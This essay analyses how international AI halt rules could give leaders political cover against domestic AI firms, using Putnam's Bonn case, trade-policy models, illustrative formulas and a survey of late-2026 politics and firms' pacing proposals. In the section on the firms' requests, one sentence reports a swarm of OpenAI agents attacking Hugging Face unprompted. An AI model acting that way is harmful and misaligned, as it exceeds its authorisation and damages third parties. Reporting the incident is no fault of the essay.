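# Tying Governments' Hands Against Domestic Industry Through International AI Halt Rules

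## What it means for an international rule to tie a government's hands

An AI halt rule is an international obligation on governments to stop or cap the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, once a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger might be a measured capability, such as a model's success at breaking into computer networks unaided, or the amount of computing power used in a single training run. The rule assures each government that the others will stop too. It also affects domestic AI firms and their investors, who stand to lose money from a halt and can punish a leader who orders one. A leader who wants a halt but fears their opposition may therefore welcome an international obligation, because it takes, or seems to take, the decision out of the leader's hands. Political scientists call this tying hands, which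 means deliberately giving up the freedom to choose otherwise later.

No AI halt rule was in force in early December 2026, though people had drafted some. The United States and China had agreed only to a dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and UN talks on autonomous weapons, a related field, had just ended without binding limits (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Evidence on how such a rule would work domestically therefore has to come from other subjects, and the best-known case is an economic summit.

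### The Bonn summit of 1978

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) begins with the quarrel that preceded the 1978 Bonn summit. After the first oil shock, the Carter administration and the weaker Western economies wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to raise growth elsewhere. The Germans and the Japanese replied that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, complained about American oil imports and the falling dollar, while Jimmy Carter's energy programme was deadlocked in Congress.

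The leaders at Bonn traded promises. Schmidt promised extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national product, Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts towards 7 percent growth. Unusually for a summit, the governments then kept nearly all of these promises.

Schmidt's concession had support within Germany, though the public mistook it for a surrender to foreigners. Officials in his office and the Economics Ministry, along with his party and the trade unions, had argued privately in early 1978 that a stimulus would be good for Germany, with an election coming in 1980. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in his coalition, the banks and the leaders of the Bundesbank (the central bank) opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed"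 into a policy he privately favoured.

Similarly, in Tokyo, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure as an argument against the Ministry of Finance. One finance official attributed the result seventy percent to foreign pressure and thirty percent to internal politics; a trade official guessed half and half. American negotiators occasionally invited foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil. Carter's closest political aides opposed a tougher energy policy even after the summit, but in April 1979 he chose gradual decontrol of American oil prices, which would bring them up to world levels by October 1981. Supporters and opponents of decontrol agree that the Bonn pledge was instrumental in that decision.

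Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary because the people in each government who wanted the policy were too few to carry it alone. He also concludes that the pressure worked only because those people were a strong minority who already wanted what the foreigners were asking for. He concedes that it is hard to establish that the policies would not have changed without the summit. Bonn is also a single episode, which he reconstructs partly from insiders' remarks.

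The minority condition is hard to meet for AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in late November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. It also quoted Donald Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". One legislator from the opposition party is much weaker support than Schmidt had at Bonn, where the factions sat in ministries and in the leaders' own offices.

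Bonn is an imperfect guide in other ways too. A stimulus is done once a parliament has passed it, but a government must keep up a halt month after month while firms ask it to give way. The pressure on Schmidt came from allies, and Putnam expects backlash, in which people oppose a demand more because it is foreign, to be more common when they see its source as an adversary. An American halt under a rule that China helped to write would run that risk.

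### Two tables, and the approval that both need

Putnam calls this situation a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time, and a sensible move in one negotiation can be ruinous in the other. A president who offers China a cap on training runs must also face the companies at home whose runs the cap would end.

Whatever the leader agrees abroad then needs ratification, which Putnam defines as any domestic process, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to be approved or carried out. A vote in the US Senate is ratification. For a halt rule, so is the willingness of cloud companies to hand over the records needed to check a computing cap. Informal resistance can defeat an agreement just as a vote can, so Putnam counts it as failed ratification when unions in a debtor country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that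 their government has negotiated. He also requires both sides to approve the identical text, so a legislature that accepts a halt rule but exempts military laboratories has rejected it unless the other parties accept the exemption.

A government's win-set is the set of all international agreements that would win enough support at home to be approved. If a legislature would accept a six-month cap on the largest training runs but refuse an open-ended stop, the win-set includes only the cap. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A win-set shrinks when ratification takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, and when people at home think they would do fine without any agreement. The second condition matters for AI because a country whose firms believe they are winning the race sees little harm in having no rule, so it would accept few rules.

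Less obviously, domestic division can enlarge the set of agreements a government could get approved at home. Putnam gives an abstract example that fits a halt rule well. Suppose the choice is between a rule with a computing-power trigger, a rule with a capability trigger, and no agreement. Of those whose approval counts, 45 percent rank them computing, nothing, capability. Another 45 percent rank them capability, nothing, computing. The last 10 percent prefer capability, then computing, then nothing. Either rule beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so a leader could win approval for either, although in a purely domestic contest the capability trigger would beat the computing trigger by the same margin. If instead 90 percent ranked them computing, nothing, capability, and the other 10 percent kept their ranking, only the computing trigger could win approval, so the more united country would leave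 its negotiator fewer options.

International negotiations can also add an option to domestic politics. Some Americans who opposed oil decontrol would have accepted it in return for export jobs, but only faster growth abroad could create those jobs, and Congress could not order that. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, which changes the available options without changing anyone's preferences. With AI, the added option is a halt by the foreign rival as well. A legislature can stop only its own country's laboratories, so some people who would vote against a halt by their country alone might vote for a joint one.

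Agreements also fail after signature, through voluntary or involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks an agreement because it benefits from doing so, for example by letting a favoured laboratory finish a run above the cap because it wants the model. It defects involuntarily when it cannot get the domestic approval it needs to deliver, as when a president signs a halt rule in good faith but cannot get the law to enforce it through the legislature. This happened after the Kennedy Round of trade talks, where American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs practice called the American Selling Price and Congress would not go along. Outsiders often cannot tell the two kinds apart, and a government has reason to keep it that way, because if it no longer wants the halt, it can let the enforcement bill die in committee and present the failure as involuntary.

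### Binding oneself, and against whom

The phrase "tying hands" covers at least three different tactics, and they differ in whom the leader is trying to move.

In its oldest sense, tying one's hands is a way to get a better price. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" convinces nobody, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take the $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains because he has given up the ability to concede. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

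Governments use limits set by their legislatures as leverage against foreign governments. If the executive bargains under a law that Congress will not change in time, the other side can see that the executive cannot concede more than the law allows. Putnam calls the range of agreements that could win domestic approval a "win-set". A small win-set is an asset until the two sides' win-sets no longer overlap and no agreement is possible. American negotiators on a halt rule might tell China, truthfully or not, that the Senate would never accept inspectors at military sites.

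Schelling noted that the seller in his example could offer the third party a little money to cancel the bet. Halt rules have a similar weakness, because a commitment like this holds only to the extent that the other party is hard to reach or has no reason to give way. If the other members of a halt rule granted a waiver to any government that asked, firms would lobby their government to request one instead of lobbying it against the halt.

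A government may also tie its hands to convince a rival that it will do what it says. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways for leaders to send this signal. They can sink costs by spending up front on something like a troop mobilisation, or tie their hands by creating audience costs, the punishment a domestic public will impose if they later back down. For AI, closing a large training cluster before talks begin would sink a cost, and a televised promise to halt if the rival halts would tie hands. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this raises the risk of war. He adds that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts and leaves this as a puzzle.

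Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to international bodies and treaties, which may work as commitments or as costly signals. Signing a halt rule could be either. A government might join mainly to show a rival that it is serious, and its joining would then be little evidence of whether the rule could hold it back three years later.

For a leader who fears AI firms, the tactic that matters is aimed at a domestic audience. Schmidt could tell the Finance Ministry and the Free Democrats that the Americans insisted; he had no need to impress Carter with his resolve. Gaining such an argument is one of several motives Putnam lists for leaders to negotiate. It reverses the usual bargaining line, because the leader cites the foreign negotiation as the reason for not giving way at home.

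It also depends on secrecy. Schelling's buyer has to show everyone the bet for it to work, whereas Schmidt had to hide that he wanted the outcome. The pressure on him did not have to be as irresistible as he made it look, since his opponents only had to find it hard to argue with. A loose rule can therefore work well for a willing leader, but it will not do much to constrain a leader who changes sides, or a successor.

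Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that governments really tie their hands when the stakes are very high, as in war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 has wording that lets a signatory stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty, and that no state has given a computer the power to start a war. Governments want to keep the freedom to avoid the wrong war. He limits the claim to commitments to fight, and expects governments to be more willing to tie their hands elsewhere as credibility becomes more valuable relative to flexibility.

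Where a halt falls on that scale depends on how much harm a mistaken halt would do. If a false alarm means losing a few months and then restarting, a halt rule resembles a budget rule, which governments do sign. If a government suspects that its rival is secretly training AI models during the halt, it will reason as Reiter's governments do about war and ask for a way out. Reiter also reports no clear violations of post-1945 alliance treaties, once one allows for their flexible wording. So full compliance with a halt rule would be weak evidence that the rule restrained anyone until someone had checked what its exceptions allow.

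### From the trigger to the investor

A halt rule binds governments, but companies train most frontier models, so a halt depends on several steps, any of which can fail. Suppose the rule is triggered by computing power, and a company is about to start a training run above the limit. An international body or the government itself has to establish that the run exceeds the limit. The government then has to forbid the run under its own law, for example by withdrawing a licence or issuing an order that will stand up in court. The company has to obey, which leaves it with idle chips, unpaid bills for electricity and hardware, and no new model to sell. Its investors then revise what they expect to earn.

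Investors then press the company, which presses the government. The government can ask the other members for an exemption or consider breaking the rule.

The international obligation binds only the government, and only towards other governments. A sincere leader who lacks the domestic power to stop a training run will defect involuntarily, however strict the treaty is. If the leader's own agency must certify that the limit has been reached, everyone can see that the decision is still made at home, and the leader will have trouble blaming anyone abroad. A trigger that an outside body declares gives the leader a better excuse, but it is also the kind of automatic commitment that governments avoid in Reiter's account.

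These effects begin before a halt is triggered. Investors who expect a halt will price it in, and firms will start to fight it while diplomats are still drafting the rule. Putnam notes that the expectation of rejection at home can end negotiations before anyone votes.

### Cover and exit cost

Two things can keep a leader from abandoning a halt rule. Cover is the share of domestic blame for the halt that moves from the leader to the outside rule. Exit cost is what a government loses by openly leaving the agreement. People confuse them because both make a halt easier to sustain, but a rule can provide either one without the other.

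The Bonn agreement had both, but unevenly spread. Carter's behaviour shows the exit cost. The agreement had no provisions on sequence, and Germany and Japan irreversibly carried out their parts more than six months before he acted on oil prices and nearly two years before decontrol took effect. A pure opportunist who already had what he wanted from them would have dropped his side. Yet almost nobody in the administration, on either side of the argument, treated the pledge as irrelevant, which Putnam attributes to the serious political and diplomatic damage that reneging would have caused.

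There is less evidence of political cover in Carter's case. His domestic advisers got the full price rise postponed until after the 1980 election, which suggests that they did not expect motorists to blame the Germans. Schmidt had more cover because the public continued to believe that he had given in. Summit statements also helped him, and one of his aides privately called an argument Schmidt had based on one of them "not intellectually valid, but politically useful".

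A non-binding declaration by heads of government in favour of a halt would give a leader political cover but carry almost no penalty for leaving. The leader could cite it to a reluctant cabinet and drop it three months later. A treaty that cut off any departing member's access to advanced chips would carry a heavy penalty for leaving. But if the leader had spent two years campaigning for that treaty, it would give almost no cover, because investors would know the halt was the leader's idea.

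A rough inequality keeps the two apart. Let B be the domestic blame that a halt causes, c the cover, as a share between 0 and 1, and E the part of the exit cost that the leader personally feels, on the same scale as B. Leave aside what the leader thinks the halt is worth. Then staying and complying costs (1 − c)B, leaving openly costs E, and the leader stays when

(1 − c)B < E.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B = 10 and E = 3. If cover is 0.5, the leader still faces 5 points of blame, which is more than E, so the leader leaves the agreement. If cover is 0.8, only 2 points remain, and the leader stays. A designer who cannot raise cover above 0.5 could also keep the leader in by raising E above 5.

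The calculation is the same for both routes, but they fail in different circumstances. Cover lasts only while people at home accept the excuse, and it is of no use to a leader who never wanted a halt and is not looking for an excuse. Exit cost works on that leader too, and on a successor who won office by promising to restart training. But it applies only when a government leaves openly. A government that stays in the agreement and quietly stops applying it does not face that cost until somebody notices.

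## Whether the government wants to be bound

The condition for staying in an agreement, (1 − c)B < E, leaves out how much the leader values a halt. That is hard to judge, and good drafting cannot make up for getting it wrong. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged one another's domestic politics, and most of the American officials did not understand the game Schmidt was playing at home.

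### What a leader gains from an agreement

International talks take up a leader's time and carry political risk, and Putnam lists three motives for entering them anyway. A leader may expect the agreement to be popular, or to bring results that voters reward, such as faster growth. A leader may want to tip the balance at home towards a policy they already favour but cannot enact alone. Or a leader may act on their own idea of the national interest, which Putnam thinks best explains Jimmy Carter's efforts for the Panama Canal Treaty and Woodrow Wilson's for the Treaty of Versailles.

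A government wants cover only when it wishes to tip the balance at home. Besides Bonn, Putnam's example is Italy's negotiations with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1974 and 1977. Italian conservatives used the Fund's demands to make policy changes they could not have made otherwise, and he calls it misleading to say that the IMF "imposed" such programmes. He also notes that the economist Luigi Spaventa read the episode differently, arguing that the unions and the Communists favoured the austerity measures too and found the Fund's demands helpful in dealing with their own members. If Spaventa is right, the same foreign demands gave cover to rival groups at the same time.

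A leader who signs a halt agreement to gain popularity wants credit for it, and would struggle to keep telling voters "I stopped this" while telling investors "they made me stop it." The popularity motive is plausible for AI. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A leader who believed that poll and expected the issue to decide votes would want credit for a halt.

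A leader can also refuse to be bound, whatever the motive. Putnam argues that a chief negotiator in effect has a veto, so a deal that could win approval at home still fails if the negotiator opposes it. As the best evidence, he cites the Versailles treaty, which perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured in 1919 with certain reservations. Britain and France could have accepted those reservations, but Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Public support for an AI halt rule would therefore not be enough to produce one if the president opposed it.

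Leaders also protect the coalition that put them in office. A trade deal that helps Silicon Valley and hurts steelworkers suits a president who never had the steelworkers' votes, and Putnam thinks a rival who depends on those votes might find it hard or even impossible to benefit politically from the same deal. If AI firms and their shareholders belong to a leader's coalition, the leader loses supporters by signing a halt rule, and an excuse only reduces that loss.

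A leader's veto is weaker when using it endangers the leader. Putnam's example is the Vietnam War, where discontent in the United States affected the terms reached at the Paris talks. If the other government knew that voters would remove a president who refused a halt, it could hold out for better terms.

In a 1994 paper, *Why the European Community Strengthens the State*, Andrew Moravcsik argued more broadly that international cooperation strengthens national executives against their own legislatures and interest groups. In his account, executives decide which proposals come up, and parliaments often have to take or leave the finished package. Executives also know more than anyone else at home about what foreign governments would accept, and they can justify a policy as necessary for cooperation.

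By Moravcsik's argument, a leader can gain from negotiating about AI without wanting to limit it. Officials who exchange test results with a foreign government learn things that Congress and the companies do not know, and they decide what to pass on. A government's willingness to hold talks is therefore weak evidence that it wants to be bound.

### Signing to escape one's own lobbies

Trade economists have worked out more exactly when a government gains by binding itself against domestic lobbies. An industry that wants a tariff can offer the government campaign money or other support, and the government will accept only if the offer makes up for the harm the tariff does to everyone else. It would therefore seem that a government never gains by binding itself, and one that can extract more than that is better off keeping the power to grant tariffs.

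*The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare 1996, published 1998) showed that this reasoning leaves out the money investors put into the industry before it bargains with the government, because they expect the tariff. The industry pays for the harm the tariff does after the bargaining, but nobody pays for the misplaced investment.

Their model concerns a small country that cannot affect world prices. Its government maximises aW + C, where W is national welfare, C is political contributions, and a is the weight it gives to welfare. Investors choose an industry for their capital and cannot move it afterwards. The organised industries then bargain with the government over tariffs. If they fail to agree, the country has free trade and the industries contribute nothing. If they agree, the government gets a fraction s of the joint gain J and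 the industries get the rest.

Before any of this, the government may sign an agreement that commits it to free trade. It then gives up sJ. In return, investors who know that lobbying is pointless put their capital where it earns most at world prices, and the country avoids the loss from misplaced investment, L. So the government gains by signing when

aL > sJ.

Both sides of this condition depend on s. If s is 0, the government gets nothing from the bargain beyond compensation for the tariff, so any misplaced investment is reason enough to sign. If s is 1, the industries keep nothing extra from a tariff, so investors have almost no reason to crowd into them. L is then close to 0 and the government keeps all of J, so it should not sign. Tying its hands therefore benefits a government only when it bargains badly with its lobbies.

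### The same bargain over data centres

For AI, a halt takes the place of free trade and continued training takes the place of the tariff. Companies decide how many data centres to build for training, expecting the government to give way rather than impose a halt. Once the data centres are built, a halt would strand them, so the companies have more reason to fight it.

As an invented example, suppose a country would need only 2 data centres during a halt, to run existing models. If training continues, each data centre yields firms and the government a combined gain of 10, net of the harm the government sees in the training. Under a halt, building k extra data centres wastes k²/2, because the money would have earned more elsewhere. If the government's share of the gain is s, firms expect to keep 10(1 − s) on each data centre. They build until the last one wastes that much, so k = 10(1 − s).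 The government weighs waste and the firms' offers equally. When it bargains, the data centres are already built and the alternative to a deal is a halt, so it bears the waste itself.

A government with s = 0.1 gets 9 surplus data centres, which waste 40.5, and receives 11 from the firms, so it does better by signing a halt rule before construction starts. A government with s = 0.5 gets 5 surplus data centres, which waste 12.5, and receives 35, so it does better by not signing. At about s = 0.28, a government does equally well either way.

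The rule helps only if investors believe the government will honour it. If they put the chance at one in three, the weak government's firms build 6 surplus data centres instead of 9, and the waste is still 18. A rule with an obvious way out would change building plans very little, so when the trigger came the government would face nearly the same lobby as it would without the rule.

In this model, a weak government can always refuse the firms and impose free trade, or a halt, but it gets little from them in return for agreeing to their demands. Schmidt was weak at Bonn in a different sense, because his coalition would not let him act. The designer of a halt rule should know which kind of weakness a government has. A government that gets little from the firms needs the rule before the data centres are built, while one that lacks a majority can use it whenever its opponents can be outvoted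 or embarrassed.

The model also assumes that there is something to bargain over. If a leader thinks the harm from continued training exceeds everything the firms could gain from it, J is negative, no offer is good enough, and the leader halts training without a rule. A government that signs for the reason in the model must be worried enough to prefer a halt but not so worried that it would refuse every offer. Many leaders may be in that position when the warning signs are ambiguous, and fewer may be after a disaster.

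Firms will resist a rule more if their investments have no other use. The earlier model let the government choose only between free trade and no commitment, and it kept lobbies out of the drafting. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (2005) drop these simplifications in *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements*. In their model, owners of capital that can easily move to another industry lose little from an agreement and let it cut tariffs deeply, while owners whose capital is stuck fight it. They suggest farming as an example, since land has few other uses and trade talks have changed farm tariffs little, but they know of no study that tests the link.

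Chips that train models can also run finished models for paying customers, so much of the hardware would stay in use under a halt on training alone. Some of the investment has no second use. For example, a company whose share price depends on expectations for its next model could not recover that value in another industry. A halt that also stopped companies from offering new services on existing models would strand the chips as well, and lobbying against it would grow.

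The timing of trade liberalisation in the newer model is less encouraging for a halt. Tariffs fall in two stages, first with an immediate cut because each country's tariffs hurt the other, and then gradually. The gradual decline comes from the domestic problem, since owners of stuck capital will pay to keep protection for the next few years but not for the period after they have moved out. A halt that responds to a dangerous capability cannot wait for capital to move. It would hit firms while all their capital was still in place, so they would have a strong reason to fight it.

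Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare explain why trade agreements usually set a ceiling on tariffs instead of an exact level. Under a ceiling the government can still go lower, so the industry has to keep paying to prevent that, which makes investing in it less attractive. The equivalent for AI would be an international cap on computing power that lets each government set a stricter national limit. Firms would have to lobby to keep the full allowance, and would have less reason to overbuild.

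A government that only wants to bind itself against its own lobbies could pass a law or amend its constitution without bargaining with anyone abroad. A treaty binds it more tightly only if its partners would punish a breach, which they would do only if the breach hurt them. A small country's tariff may not hurt its trade partners. But breaking a halt rule would give the offending country a lead in a technology its rivals fear, so they would have a strong reason to react. This makes an international halt rule a better commitment than most trade agreements.

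The objection is stronger, however, when a rule is first being negotiated. Agreements among rivals are slow to negotiate and full of compromises, and a government is unlikely to take that on just to discipline its own firms. The model explains much better why a government joins an existing rule. No halt rule exists yet, so the governments that create the first one will need another motive, most likely stopping a rival. Governments that fear their own AI firms could join later.

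There is some evidence that governments want to be bound in trade. Limão and Tovar (2011), in *Policy Choice*, found that governments with more bargaining power over an industry chose looser limits on their own tariffs in trade agreements, and that the pattern was stronger where the industry was organised. In their model, committing improves the bargaining position of a government that is weak relative to its interest groups. Drazen and Limão (2004), in *Government Gains from Self-Restraint*, reached a related result for direct payments, which a government gains by capping. But tariffs are a mild test of whether governments would want to be bound on AI, because no government fears that a rival will use lower tariffs to overtake it militarily.

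Limão and Tovar also found that governments that had bound their tariffs became more likely to use other import barriers, and used stricter ones, although these did more damage for the same benefit to the industry. A government under a halt rule could similarly favour its AI firms with looser rules for smaller training runs, contracts for military models or cheap electricity for idle sites. Such favours might reduce the firms' opposition enough for the halt to last, but some would defeat its purpose.

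### Four kinds of leader

Adding the leader's own view to the earlier condition separates the cases. Let V be what a halt is worth to the leader, on the same scale as the blame B, negative if the leader dislikes the halt itself. Without a rule the leader orders a halt when V > B. Under a rule the leader complies when

(1 − c)B < E + V.

The table uses invented numbers again, with cover c = 0.5 and an exit cost E = 3.

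| Leader | V | B | Orders a halt without a rule? | Complies under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing but weak | 6 | 10 | No | Yes (5 < 9) |
| Willing and strong | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes (2 < 9) |
| Indifferent | 0 | 10 | No | No (5 > 3) |
| Hostile | −4 | 10 | No | No (5 > −1) |

Only the willing but weak leader has a reason to seek cover. The willing and strong leader would halt anyway but may still want the rule because it stops a rival, so a designer should offer that leader reliable inspections of the rival instead of cover. An indifferent leader would not seek a rule but might inherit one. More cover would then help, as it did in the earlier example once c reached 0.8. A hostile leader would still leave at c = 0.8 unless the exit cost rose above 6.

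The numbers are based on the assumption that the rule gives every leader equally useful political cover, which makes the rule look more effective than it is. A leader hostile to the rule does not want voters to think that the halt was unavoidable, and may prefer to denounce the rule and gain popularity by leaving. The exit cost then also has to outweigh that gain in popularity.

Public statements don't show whether a leader opposes a halt or wants one but is too weak to impose it alone, because both kinds of leader object in public. Schmidt looked reluctant too, but people in his own office were already arguing for the policy, which revealed his willingness to those who could see it. For AI, similar evidence would be officials who have prepared a domestic halt and lost the argument, or a government that quietly builds the power to enforce one while its leader complains. A designer of halt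 rules who finds neither should assume that the objections are sincere.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

Donald Trump's statements put him among the leaders hostile to a halt. He opposed "globalist regulation", according to VOA, which rules out both a halt and the international rules that would give him political cover for one. AP reported that he bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, which he saw as critical for global competition and a driver of the stock market. At his September meeting with Xi Jinping, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

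A halt rule would address some of these reasons but not others. If Trump's main worry is losing to China, a halt that verifiably stopped China too would resolve it, at least in principle. But Berkowitz reports that Trump has said beating China is what matters most in the AI race, which suggests that even an equal halt might disappoint him. A halt would not protect the stock market, which would fall whichever country stopped first.

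In September 2026 Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety auditors, though it allowed for the possibility of later regulation. Trump encouraged "self-policing". The accord does not bind the government, so a president who wanted to resist the firms could not cite it as an outside obligation. If anything, it helps a president who wants to do little, because he can point to the auditors when Congress asks for a law.

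The agreements with China went no further on development. Besides the dialogue, the two governments agreed in September to open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, the Straits Times reports. The arrangement involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

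Bessent added that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". After the September summit, Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Governments that have not settled when to use the channel are far from agreeing on which capability should stop a training run. Still, the dialogue could help a later halt rule, since a capability trigger would need shared testing methods.

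China's wishes are harder to determine, since the main accounts of the dialogue come from American officials. Beijing accepted an arrangement that leaves its developers free to continue, which could mean that it is indifferent or hostile to a halt, or that it would accept one but does not expect Washington to offer it.

Xi Jinping does not have to win over voters or a hostile legislature, and Chinese AI firms cannot fund an opponent against him. B in the table is therefore low, and a Chinese leader who wanted a halt could probably order one. In the trade model, too, a government with the upper hand over its firms gains little from tying its hands. An outside rule would be useful, if at all, against ministries, provincial governments or military programmes that want to keep building. Accounts of China's entry to the World Trade Organization often describe outside rules as serving that purpose.

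The same strength is a disadvantage in negotiations. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim credibly that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. The same reasoning applies to broken promises. When an American president fails to keep a promise, other governments can believe that Congress or the courts prevented it. Few would believe that Chinese companies had forced Beijing to break one, so a Chinese breach would look voluntary from the first day, and the United States might react faster to it.

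A foreign rule can also hurt a party-state at home. If the ruling party presents itself as defending the nation against American pressure, a halt that appears to come from Washington could add to the blame instead of shifting it, which would make c negative in the formula. Beijing would then prefer to announce a halt as its own decision, in parallel with an American one, and requiring visible foreign control would lose a partner that might have complied anyway.

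The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations to take extra steps to assess and reduce risks. These duties do not amount to a halt, but they show that member states will accept a common limit set outside their capitals. Europe also hosts few of the companies that train frontier models, so a halt would do its leaders less political harm at home than it would do an American president. European governments may therefore look willing and strong even though they have little frontier training to stop.

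EU governments would have more trouble getting a halt rule approved. Putnam points out that some agreements need consent at several levels, as with European farm policy. Changing that policy took unanimity among the member states, and each government had to win support at home, sometimes from every party in a coalition. An EU-wide halt rule could need the same approvals. A national leader could use the familiar excuse of blaming "Brussels" for a halt, but each level of approval gives firms another chance to block the rule.

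In the United States, the pressure for limits comes from Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027. AP lists proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow development, and the advocacy group Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI work. Industry leaders have also said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development.

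These are domestic measures, and none that AP lists depends on what another government does. Sanders's ban would be the weaker kind of commitment, a law that a later Congress could repeal. The lawmakers who want limits cannot negotiate an international halt rule themselves, because the president conducts the talks. They could pass a domestic halt, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

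That leaves the United States with people who want a halt and a president who does not, the reverse of Schmidt's position at Bonn. Trump is not seeking political cover for a halt, so an international rule could not give him any. It could give cover to members of Congress who favour a halt but fear the industry, though only after a president had agreed to it. Anyone drafting such a rule in 2026 would be writing it mainly for Trump's successor, or for Trump himself if an accident changed his mind.

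## What AI firms and their investors want from a halt rule

The case for tying governments' hands depends on AI firms opposing a halt, just as the trade model depends on industries wanting a tariff. A later president who wanted a halt would need an international rule as an excuse only if the firms fought it. But in 2026, the heads of several leading AI firms asked governments for limits. Their proposals fall well short of an open-ended halt, so they would probably stop supporting limits beyond some point, and whoever designs the rule needs to know what that point is.

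### What the firms asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signers later passed 1,300, and the blogger Willison highlighted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI models do AI research themselves. It did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, according to Don't Worry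 About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He thought that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan would give outside evaluators employee-like access inside each company, then have companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

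On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Under that limit, a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a more capable successor, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Anthropic already makes its own frontier-advancing models wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company had also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

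Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet the fifth element of his law, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. This is a conditional halt, though it isn't called one. If governments wrote the same clause into an agreement with each other, it would be an AI halt rule that ends once a developer has adequate safeguards.

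Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities that would rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI proposes setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

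Both companies accept a conditional halt in principle, but they disagree about who should impose it. Anthropic wants a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's plan relies on standards the companies agree among themselves, with no specific role for governments and nobody named to check compliance. The same article reports Pachocki's admission that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. A president could quote Anthropic's proposal to a company that resisted a halt, but OpenAI's contains little to enforce.

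Other endorsements are more limited. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" in September, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A halt on training would stop research that he expects to continue.

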